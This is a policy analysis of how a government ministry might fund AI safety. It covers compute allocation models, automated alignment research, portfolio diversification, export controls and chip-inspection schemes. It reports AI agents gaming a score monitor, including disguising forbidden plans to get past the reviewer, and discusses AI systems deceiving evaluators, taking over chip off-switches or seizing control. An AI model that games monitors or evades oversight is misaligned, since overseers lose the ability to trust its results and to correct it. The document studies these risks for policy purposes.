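where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves all the danger that follows, and at full speed this takes the laboratory eight months. If safety research receives a share *s* of the computing power, the speed of learning relative to full speed is

½ + ½ √(*s* / 5%).

When the laboratory sets aside 5 percent of its computing power for safety, half of its learning speed comes from work that doesn't need that share, such as studying models it has already released. The rest grows with the square root of the share, so returns diminish. Raising the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Doubling the speed from the 5 percent level takes 45 percent of all the computing power, and tripling it would take 125 percent, more than the laboratory has.

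A regulator then looks for the division with the lowest probability of catastrophe. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no milestone may slip by more than a year. The table shows the best plans Gan found that leave capability research at 50 percent, with all figures in percent.

| Plan | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
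|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5 | 45 | 75.0 |
| Constant shares | 14.8 | 35.2 | 57.7 |
| Two stages | 25.8, then 5 | 24.2, then 45 | 52.1 |
| Twelve stages | Over a third, falling to 5 | The rest | 51.0 |

Customers lose the same amount under the last three plans, so the drop from 57.7 to 51.0 percent comes entirely from timing. Knowledge gained earlier protects people for more of the climb. Customers also lose less when they give up computing power early, because the models are not yet as useful. "Early" still covers most of the period, since the two-stage plan switches after 30 percent of the climb, which takes about 12 of the 18 months because progress accelerates. This plan achieves more than four fifths of the gain from timing, so a regulator wouldn't need a complicated schedule.

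The case for early safety research rests partly on the formula's assumption that learning depends on the share of computing power used, not the amount. A 25 percent share at the start therefore produces as much learning as the same share six months later, with half as many chips. In a variant where the amount also matters, growth in computing power is no longer a reason to spend early, although the other reasons remain. Waiting could also be better if safety research became more than about three times as productive during the climb, which might happen if AI systems took over much of it.

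The productivity of safety research, like the 75 percent figure, is an assumption. Gan set it so that a year's pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40 percent. If the pause reduced it only to 50 percent, the twelve-stage plan would leave a risk of 58 percent instead of 51. With a starting probability of 10 percent, the same plan would leave a risk of 5.3 percent, so someone who doubts the 75 percent figure could still favour moving computing power to safety early.

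The model comes from a working paper by a single economist, who used Anthropic's Claude for much of the algebra and code and checked the output. It includes only one regulated laboratory and represents that laboratory's rivals as a fixed deadline. The case for early spending is more useful to a funder than the exact percentages.

### Who should give up the computing power

The plans in the table take computing power from customers, which leaves the pace of progress unchanged. The regulator could take it from capability research instead. Each percentage point taken this way delays the end of the climb by about three days, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up. People also spend more time exposed to each level of capability, but in Gan's baseline the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure. A point taken from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than one taken from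 customers.

Delay also hurts customers, because better models reach them later. They may also wait longer for the half of the computing power that capability research no longer needs after the climb. If customers could use all of that half at once, finishing on time is valuable to them, and they should fund the extra safety research. If they couldn't use it, delay does them little harm, and capability research should contribute as well. In the baseline, the answer to who should fund the research changes when customers can use 63.5 percent of the laboratory's computing power after the climb.

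Several plausible changes reverse the answer:

- If capability research already takes more than 64 percent of the computing power, losing a point slows it less, so it should contribute whatever customers can use.
- If the regulator asks for a sacrifice of more than about 30 percent of services, customers have so little computing power left that each further point hurts them badly. Capability research then becomes the cheaper source.
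- If extra services quickly lose their value to customers as they receive more, taking a lot away from them is costly, and capability research should again contribute.
- If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing progress mostly prolongs exposure to danger. Taking a point from customers then removes more danger.

Estimates of research's share of computing power at real companies fall on both sides of the 64 percent limit. Gan cites figures of about three quarters for OpenAI in 2024, half for OpenAI in 2025 and 60 percent for Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic's stock market filing shows that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 was not for serving paying customers. That suggests Anthropic should move some computing power out of capability research, but the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the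 true research share could be below the limit.

With lost services limited to 11.5 percent, the timing of spending matters more than its source. Spending early lowers the risk by 6.7 percentage points. Allowing cuts to capability research lowers it by at most 0.9 points more than the best plan that takes all the resources from customers.

A ministry could not pay for a shift of this size. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gan. At that rate, one percent of a year's spending is about $220 million, more than the ministry's whole £100 million. A law requiring a minimum share for safety research could direct far more computing power to such work than grants could, but only if inspectors can recognise safety research.

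### Committing before anyone knows how well research works

Gan tests constant shares on 13 versions of the technology. The regulator fixes these shares before knowing how well safety research works. In some versions research is weak, in others knowledge is less effective on stronger models, and in three safety work also makes AI systems more capable. Gan uses minimax regret to choose the rule for dividing the computing power.

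If customers can use all the computing power that capability research frees, the chosen rule gives 14.5 percent to safety and takes all the increase from customers. The table shows the probability of catastrophe, in percent, for eight of the 13 versions. Regret is in percentage points.

| How safety research works | Full speed | Chosen rule | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0 | 58.1 | 0 |
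| Half again as productive | 51.1 | 30.7 | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9 | 96.8 | 0 |
| Knowledge loses half its effect by the end of the climb | 87.4 | 77.1 | 0 |
| Safety work also advances capability | 75.0 | 58.7 | 5.4 |
| Safety work advances capability and benefits from growing computing power | 59.2 | 36.2 | 5.9 |
| Research is weak, loses effect and advances capability | 98.6 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
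| Danger continues after the climb | 99.98 | 99.25 | 0 |

The worst regret is 5.9 points, and learning in advance whether safety work also advances capability would remove all of it. Learning whether research is weak would not reduce it, because a regulator who found that it was would still want to give it as much computing power as customers could spare.

That result holds for a regulator who chooses only how much of one laboratory's computing power goes to safety. The ministry can also spend its money on chip monitoring or testing, and in its example the best option depends on the success of alignment research. Evidence about how well research works could therefore be valuable to the ministry, even though it has no value in this exercise. Gan warns that the exercise does not measure the value of such evidence in general.

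A rule can have low regret and still leave a very high risk. In the version where danger continues after the climb, the chosen rule does as well as any on Gan's list but leaves a 99.25 percent chance of catastrophe. When research is weak, loses its effect and advances capability, the chance is 98.1 percent. Few people would call these results acceptable, so a rule that minimises regret need not be robust. If the ministry thought versions like these were likely, it would have good reason to look beyond alignment research for protection.

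The benefit of alignment research also depends on how productive it is and how well its results carry over. In the baseline, the chosen rule lowers the risk by 17 percentage points. If knowledge loses half its effect by the end of the climb, the reduction falls to about 10 points. If research is a quarter as productive, the reduction is about 1 point, although the chance of avoiding catastrophe still rises by more than half, from 2.1 to 3.3 percent.

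### Whether safety work speeds up capability

Capability spillover is the main source of regret in Gan's exercise, but it does little direct harm. A unit of computing power used for safety research advances capability a fifth as much as a unit used for capability research. Under the chosen rule, this speeds up progress by less than 2 percent and raises the risk by 0.6 points. The regret arises because faster progress gives customers better services, which would have allowed the regulator to take more computing power from them for safety. A regulator who knew about the spillover could have reduced the risk to about 53 percent, lower than in the baseline.

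Spillover could do more damage outside this model. Suppose a grant pays for a method that makes AI models follow instructions more reliably. The method also makes the models easier to sell, so a company that uses it earns more and can train a stronger model sooner, and its rivals may copy the method. But companies have a strong incentive to look for profitable methods themselves, so the grant might bring this one forward by only a few months. They are also more likely to adopt a safety method that improves their product than one that makes it worse.

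*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with their general capability and the computing power used to train them. Scores on around half of the safety tests largely tracked general capability. The link was strong for tests of truthfulness and alignment, and much weaker for tests of bias. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and of the risk of helping to make weapons.

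These correlations don't prove that safety research makes models more capable. A stronger model may score better on truthfulness because it knows more facts, even if no safety researcher worked on it. The finding is more useful for judging what a grant adds. If a score would have risen with the next generation of models, the funder should not pay for the improvement or count it as progress in safety. By this standard, research on reducing sycophancy looks like a better use of grant money, because sycophancy would probably get worse as models get stronger. The models in the comparison are now more than two years old, so a funder should repeat the comparison on current ones.

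Newer work has produced large safety gains without an obvious loss of capability. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) rejected any training method that clearly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. It did not reject methods that raised those scores, so the check could not rule out spillover into capability. The training took only about half an hour on one chip and mostly used the model's own answers, which probably left little room for a large gain in capability.

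Their software could contribute to spillover in another way. It lets AI agents invent, test and improve training methods, and Anthropic has published it for anyone to use. A developer could replace the safety tests with tests of programming skill and leave most of the rest unchanged. But publication still helps safety researchers outside the large companies, who have fewer tools of their own, and companies trying to automate capability research probably have similar software already.

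A funder can ask applicants who else would use their results and for what. Some work, such as finding out whether a model conceals its abilities, offers little commercial advantage. If the work has an obvious commercial use, the ministry could ask the company that benefits to pay for it.

### Research done by AI systems

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether AI systems could do alignment research themselves. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, leaking private information and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

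1. The agents read a survey of earlier research and a list of the methods tried so far, with their scores.
2. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A second AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small model with the method, and separate software scored the result on three to five safety tests.
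5. The agents shared the scores and began again.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is some evidence that results carry over. But the largest model was far smaller than a leading commercial model, and the researchers did not check whether the improvements persist after long training on other tasks.

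The researchers also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with an average of 20 percent for six human proposals, according to Anthropic. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

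An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not much less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. But for that money the agents deliver many tested methods, while the person delivers one untested idea. These figures exclude the cost of the chips that train the models.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is the most encouraging result for the hope that each generation of AI can help align the next. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures.

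The monitoring system caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually they resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but a few disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The monitor used the same model as the agents, so it might have shared some of their blind spots. Agents that tried harder to hide their cheating could also be more difficult to catch.

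These results strengthen the case for buying computing power for problems where tests can distinguish good answers from bad ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment in which Claude looked for ways for weak models to supervise stronger ones. Anthropic concluded that automated research was already practical on problems whose outcomes can be graded, and that designing the tests was becoming the main bottleneck. The August study supports this, since methods the agents developed using a single test did not work well on others. Better evaluation would therefore make automated alignment research more valuable.

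A study of ten measurable failures cannot show how to deal with dangers that have no test yet. The researchers' blog post about the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title describes the evidence better because it limits the claim to well-characterised failures. Harder problems may also need much longer experiments. A single 50-hour trial uses as much computing time as 100 half-hour trials, so agents would lose much of the advantage they get from trying many methods.

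Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute make a more serious objection in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They warn that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents doing the research don't intend to deceive anyone. Somebody has to judge what an experiment on today's models implies about a more powerful one, and experts often do this badly. If people reward agents for research that looks convincing, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

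Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine the results. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may make the same mistake in a hundred different studies. A reader who took the studies as independent would be far too confident in their shared conclusion. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but an error in alignment research might lead a company to deploy a system that could cause irreversible harm.

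This objection applies to the last step, when somebody has to decide whether a whole system is safe. It doesn't undermine the August result, which relied on tests chosen in advance to measure whether a method worked. The ministry could pay for computing power to search for fixes to known failures, and for people to design the tests, look for unknown failures and challenge the overall conclusion. If it has to choose which to fund first, it should usually start with the people, because researchers who can do this work need years of training, while the ministry can rent computing power much faster.

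Human research also supplied many of the ideas that the agents improved. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' proposals built on one published technique. In a single trial without the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap instead of 29 percent. Giving an agent a specific human idea to start from did not improve its results, perhaps because every agent had already read the published research. Without new human work to read, later agents might run short of new ideas.

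### Bets that can fail separately

Since nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, a funder has reason to support several. How much protection this gives depends on which assumptions they share. Suppose a project can succeed only if some assumption is true, such as that future AI systems will resemble today's. If the assumption has a 25 percent chance of being true, and the project has an 80 percent chance of success when it is, the project's overall chance of success is 20 percent. The table gives the chance, in percent, that at least one project succeeds.

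| Number of projects | All share one assumption | Each has its own assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 4 | 25 | 59 |
| 10 | 25 | 89 |

Two projects with separate assumptions are more likely to produce a success than any number of projects that share one assumption. Even a project that rests on an unlikely assumption can be worth a grant. If the ministry already funds ten projects that share an assumption, adding one that rests on a separate assumption and has only a 4 percent chance of success raises the chance that at least one project succeeds from 25 to 28 percent, while an eleventh project of the same kind adds almost nothing.

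*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) applies this reasoning to real research groups. Those who expect future systems to resemble current ones run experiments on current models, while those who don't tend to work on theory or look for safer designs. Groups also disagree about whether people should write rules for an AI system directly or let it learn from human feedback, and whether a single large system is easier to make safe than one built from separate parts. Krakovna considers a line of research worthwhile if it covers a reasonable assumption that others neglect. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's theoretical work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

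*Safetywashing* concludes nearly the opposite, that alignment theory has been a counterproductive guide and measurement should replace it. Measurement lets people see when an idea fails. But if every project has to improve a score on today's models, they all depend on the assumption that today's models are a good guide to later ones. A funder can reasonably give most of its money to experiments and still keep some for work that would be useful if that assumption is wrong.

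The same problem arises when a developer combines several safety techniques in one system, hoping that if one fails, another will prevent harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways they can fail. As with tests that all miss the same dangerous models, techniques that fail under the same conditions protect no better together than one does alone. Funding a set of techniques that fail under different conditions is therefore worth more than their separate results suggest.

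In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents that explored a wider range of ideas scored no higher, and giving five agents different human ideas made no difference. However, the tests were fixed in advance and the agents could see their scores, so they had less need to hedge. When the researchers forced agents to propose more novel methods, the result was much better in later checks for power-seeking but worse for sycophancy. A variety of ideas matters more when a funder won't learn which assumption was right until it is too late to change course.

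The number of grants is a poor measure of diversification, because the Alignment Project's first 60 projects might depend on 20 separate assumptions or on three. The ministry could ask each applicant what would have to be true for the work to be useful, group the proposals by their answers, and fund the best in each group before funding a second from any group. Reviewers who share an assumption may still reject every proposal that contradicts it. As a partial remedy, Krakovna mentions removing the weak proposals and choosing among the rest by lottery.

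## What compute governance is worth

In the ministry's example, compute governance protects best when alignment research is too slow and tests miss the danger. It is valuable mostly because it lets governments check or slow AI development later, since a list of who owns which chips does not prevent a disaster on its own. The ministry therefore has to ask whether the tools for checking or slowing development will be ready, whether anyone will use them, and whether chips will still matter by then.

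### Why chips are a usable control point

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are hard to control because people can copy them so easily. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern because officials can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because very few companies make the chips.

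A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It needs a large building, a power connection and permits, so its owner would struggle to hide it. Inspectors can count the chips and look up how fast they are. Whoever holds the chips can also cut off a user, which nobody can do with an algorithm once it is public.

When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of a machine TSMC needed to produce them. A rule that these companies follow covers nearly every advanced AI chip. It also does not affect most other computing, since fewer than one in 350,000 of the chips produced in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres.

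Controlling chips lets a government act before a dangerous model exists. Once the model exists, thieves can steal the weights and run copies on far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it.

However, finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it. A company can train a medical model or a hacking tool on the same machines, and only its records or an inspection would show which.

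### What governments already do

The United States already practises compute governance through export controls, which aim to keep advanced chips from China and other rivals. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, extended them to cover renting chips as well as buying them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China or another restricted country access to computing power above a set limit. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already in a foreign data centre if its owner later takes on such a customer.

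Suppliers therefore have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Chips for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries with a high risk of smuggling also need a licence. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt, but they must report monthly. Officials could later use these records to check compliance with safety rules, but the records do not cover what American companies train in the United States.

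BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. BIS could move this fast because it already had the legal power and a list of controlled chips. A government without them would need much longer.

Chip export rules are harder to enforce than to write. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, calls the US Bureau of Industry and Security chronically underfunded and cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. That would be 10 percent of China's capacity for training AI, or 40 percent on higher estimates. These figures are second-hand, and the wide range suggests that nobody knows the true amount.

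Congress is considering two bills to curb chip smuggling. One, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines from cases they help prove. It would also give BIS 120 days to set up a secure site for their reports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The other, the Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed in March, would require the Commerce Department to verify where advanced chips are, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

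Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that location tracking is not feasible at scale and that smugglers could fake a chip's position. A chip in Singapore might also serve an American company or a Chinese one, and its location would not show which. These are good reasons not to rely on location alone, but inspectors would still know to look first at chips that stop responding or respond from the wrong country.

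### How inspectors could check a training run

Export controls show who has chips. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors also need to know what the chips have been doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to find out without making developers hand over their models or data:

1. Software built into each chip saves part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments, along with a short code calculated from it. The code works like a fingerprint, because a different model would produce a different one.
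2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, check them for tampering and ask the developer for a training record that matches each fingerprint.
4. Countries that produce chips track them from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors need to find only one chip with evidence of a forbidden run. If a share *q* of all chips carries such evidence, the chance that *n* random inspections find at least one is

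1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If one chip in 1,000 carries evidence, about 2,300 inspections give a 90 percent chance of catching the developer. Larger runs use more chips, so catching them takes fewer inspections.

Shavit estimates the staff needed to find any run of 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic) among ten million chips worldwide, with 90 percent probability and within 30 days of its end. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000, this would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. If each cost £150,000 a year, including travel and equipment, the total would be about £35 million a year. The ministry's £100 million could pay for almost three years of inspections, but most of the chips are in countries where it has no authority.

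The method isn't ready to use, and Shavit presents it as a design with unsolved problems. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and the software cannot yet reliably tell these from AI training, so some chips would have to stay exempt. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. If inspectors discover a training run only after it has ended, the developer may already have copied the model elsewhere. Inspectors could catch runs earlier by looking for smaller amounts of computing, but that would take more inspections.

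A new mechanism could spread quickly if the number of chips grows fast. Suppose every new chip has it from today, the world's AI computing power doubles each year, and no old chips wear out. After three years, seven eighths of the total will have the mechanism. But the remaining eighth will equal all of today's AI computing power, which is enough to repeat the largest training runs so far.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a method that needs no new hardware. An AI company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability research and other uses, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. They concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.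 If that means 6 percent of a company's computing power, a company capped at 15 percent for capability research could be using 21 percent. Auditors would also find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, a problem Gan raises.

| What the money buys | What it shows or allows | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff for export controls | Who buys and rents chips abroad | In use |
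| Reporting by cloud providers | Who uses large amounts of computing power | Needs a law in most places, and partly in use under US export rules |
| International chip register | Who owns the chips | Proposed, needs agreement between countries |
| Audited company records | How much goes to capability research | Detailed proposal |
| Location checks | Where a chip is | In a bill before Congress, with disputed feasibility |
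| Usage records on chips, with inspections | Whether a large training run broke the rules | Research design |
| Remote limits on chips | Stopping forbidden uses | Speculative |

Remote limits could take several forms. A chip might need a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, or it might connect only to a fixed number of other chips, which would prevent anyone from building a large cluster. Several parties might also have to approve a large training run before the chips would run it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues describe these ideas as directions for research, because nobody has shown that they work or withstand attack.

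### Valuing the option to slow down

Suppose the ministry's monitoring scheme has a 60 percent chance of being ready in time. If it is ready, there is a 30 percent chance that governments use it to slow or stop a dangerous project, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The expected reduction is

0.6 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.8 points.

Better engineering that raised the chance of being ready to 80 percent would bring this to 2.4 points. Doubling the chance of use to 60 percent would bring it to 3.6. Raising the chance of use by 20 percentage points would add 1.2 points, twice the 0.6 added by the same increase in the chance of being ready. The ministry in this example should therefore spend some of the money on draft laws and agreements with other countries, unless these are much harder to improve than the technology.

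The 30 percent covers both the chance that a slowdown is needed and the chance that governments act. In the ministry's earlier example, compute governance lowered the risk by 11 points compared with alignment research when the danger was hidden, but a hidden danger had only a 10 percent chance. Even if governments always acted on a hidden danger, the option would be worth only 0.6 × 0.1 × 11, or about 0.7 points.

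The 10-point reduction is also an assumption. Gan assumes that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If a pause removed the same share of the hazard in other cases, it would lower a starting estimate of 16 percent by about 10 points and a starting estimate of 10 percent by about 6.

The ministry should count only what its own money changes, so its spending is worth more where others are not already paying. Suppose the United States would build the tools anyway, with a 50 percent chance of their being ready without British help. If British money raised that chance to 60 percent, it would be worth 0.1 × 0.3 × 10, or 0.3 points.

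In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress across the industry. They argued that these tools do not yet exist and that society may need "the option to buy time". The letter had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported it on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and it later passed 1,300.

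Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the open letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it and stresses that it asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. That made the letter easier to sign, which is a reason not to read the signatures as promises to slow down later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories who disagree about the next step. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new tools would not become sprawling or excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately slowing development might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

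IFP, an American policy institute, responded in August with 23 proposals, including a fully verifiable data centre, prizes for verification technology and shared hardware for researchers to test it on. It also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, at least $84 million (about £63 million) a year, which would fund all the centre's work, not only verification. IFP suggests that countries with national AI institutes develop verification methods together, and a British ministry could help fund that work.

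Estimates of how much time the tools would gain are rough. In a blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, so governments would have to use the year to agree on something more durable. Their start date is only about six weeks after they published the proposal, which is far too soon for most of the tools in the table.

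Slowing AI development in one country could let another catch up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. This is plausible as long as Chinese developers rely heavily on American models. The less they rely on them, the more a slowdown depends on an international agreement, which would require ways for each side to verify the other's compliance.

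### How the option loses value

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. The table shows what it would take in two years to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁶ operations today, if efficiency improves threefold or sixfold a year. The chip speeds and rental prices come from Sastry and colleagues, and the assumptions about inspections come from Shavit.

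| | Today | After two years at threefold | After two years at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Rental cost of chips, at 2024 prices | $520 million | $58 million | $15 million |
| Training time on 750 H100 chips | 14 years | 19 months | Under 5 months |
| Inspectors needed to catch it | 23 | About 210 | About 830 |

A Chinese company that stayed within the new US rule's limit of about 750 chips would need 14 years to train such a model today. With sixfold yearly improvements, it could do so in under five months by late 2028 without ever needing a licence. Faster chips would also make the training cheaper, and more chips worldwide would require more inspectors.

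Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable systems will still need the largest clusters, because leading developers also benefit from better methods and use them to train stronger models. Chip controls therefore help most against dangers that appear first in the strongest systems, as loss of control might. They help less when a fixed level of ability is enough to cause harm. A model that could help somebody make a dangerous virus would stay dangerous after better models appeared, and more people could afford to train one every year. Chip controls could only delay that kind of harm, but the delay would give defenders time to prepare vaccines or repair weak computer systems.

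The reply also depends on larger training runs continuing to produce better models. It would fail if developers could split a run across many small data centres without losing much efficiency, because they would then no longer need large clusters, which are easy to detect.

Regulators can lower their thresholds as efficiency improves, but each reduction makes the system larger and more intrusive. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations affects only companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one run. A threshold of 2.8 × 10²⁴ would also cover start-ups and some universities. At some point the harm to ordinary research would outweigh the protection, and the government would need other defences.

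Some dangerous models never cross a high compute threshold. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained with fewer than 10²³ operations and matched or beat other methods. The US government's 2023 order on AI therefore set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological data.

Open-weight models weaken chip controls further because anyone can download the weights and use them without training a model. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's models with a single chip and $200. Monitoring could help a government find out that a developer was training a powerful model, but not recall the weights after publication. The government would need the power to delay publication until tests were complete.

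Developers can also make a model more capable after training by giving it more computing power when people use it, for example to produce many answers and choose the best. A limit on training would not cover this, but monitoring all large uses of chips would. The US export rule already counts access to computing power for almost any purpose, and Dean and Larsen's company records would cover use as well as training. Neither could stop somebody who needs only a few answers from a model running on an ordinary computer.

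If such changes halved the risk that monitoring could remove, from 10 points to 5, the option in the example would be worth 0.9 points instead of 1.8. So verification tools are worth more if they are ready soon, and the ministry should not assume that today's design will still protect people in ten years.

### Surveillance, concentrated power and tools that are hard to remove

A system that lets governments monitor large computers can also help an oppressive government. Records from cloud providers might reveal private information or trade secrets, so spies would want to steal the records. Sastry and colleagues warn that attackers, or an AI system acting on its own, might take over a remote off switch for chips. A government could also use such a switch to shut down its opponents' computers.

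Compute rules can favour established companies too. A compliance cost of $1 million is 10 percent of a start-up's $10 million budget, but only 0.01 percent of a $10 billion budget. The November export rule is another example. According to Holland & Knight, chip designers headquartered in Israel and other countries outside a favoured list cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. This puts a newcomer from such a country at a disadvantage to a designer that already has approval.

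These harms could cancel the option's benefit. Suppose a finished monitoring system had a 3 percent chance of helping to create a permanent dictatorship, and the ministry considered this as bad as the catastrophe it wants to prevent. If the system had a 60 percent chance of being finished, it would add 0.6 × 3, or 1.8 percentage points of risk, as much as it was expected to remove. The real chance may be far lower, but supporters of chip controls should have to argue that it is. Governments might also use the system for surveillance even if they never used it to slow AI.

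A measure's form mostly determines how easily a later government could undo it. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, in January 2025. BIS never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026. A hardware limit is much harder to withdraw because it stays in the chip for life, whoever owns it. Export controls can also have permanent effects if they lead China to build its own supply chain. Withdrawing the controls then would not make China depend on American designs again, and chips would become a weaker control point everywhere.

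Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards:

- Governments should leave small-scale AI computing and ordinary chips alone.
- Monitoring should reveal as little as possible. A chip might report only whether a training run followed the rules, for instance, without showing the model or the data.
- Governments should use chip controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.
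- Officials should regularly reconsider which technologies they control.
- The law should limit what officials may do and give people a way to challenge their decisions.

The first safeguard will become harder to keep as efficiency improves, because regulators will have to monitor ever smaller computers to catch the same capabilities. Shavit's proposal excludes personal computers for ethical reasons, accepting that inspectors will miss small training runs. IFP recommends avoiding any regulatory apparatus that governments are likely to misuse. This is a sensible condition for funding, but the likelihood of misuse is hard to judge in advance.

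The ministry can lower the danger by starting with measures that a later government could easily drop, such as trained inspectors and reporting duties with an expiry date. It can fund research on hardware limits without requiring them in chips, and ask independent security experts to attack the designs. A determined government or company could still evade these measures, because software and company records are easier to falsify than a mechanism inside a chip. If the ministry thinks a slowdown will be necessary within a few years, it may have to accept tools that are harder to remove.

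## Ranking the three investments together

The ministry's three proposals depend on one another. A halt to development, for example, only delays the harm unless researchers find a remedy, and they need tests to learn whether it works. But funders usually score proposals one at a time.

### How funders choose

Coefficient Giving applies three criteria to both causes and individual grants. Importance is the scale and severity of the problem, neglectedness is whether the problem already gets enough attention and money, and tractability is how likely more resources are to bring meaningful progress. The funder has used these criteria since its earliest days, according to an article in Stanford Social Innovation Review.

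Neglectedness matters because the first pounds spent on a problem usually do the most good. An extra £10 million is a 50 percent increase for a field that receives £20 million a year, but a 10 percent increase for one that receives £100 million. If each 1 percent increase did equal good in both fields, the money would do five times as much good in the smaller one. In Britain this favours chip monitoring, since none of the Treasury's four AI security items pays for it.

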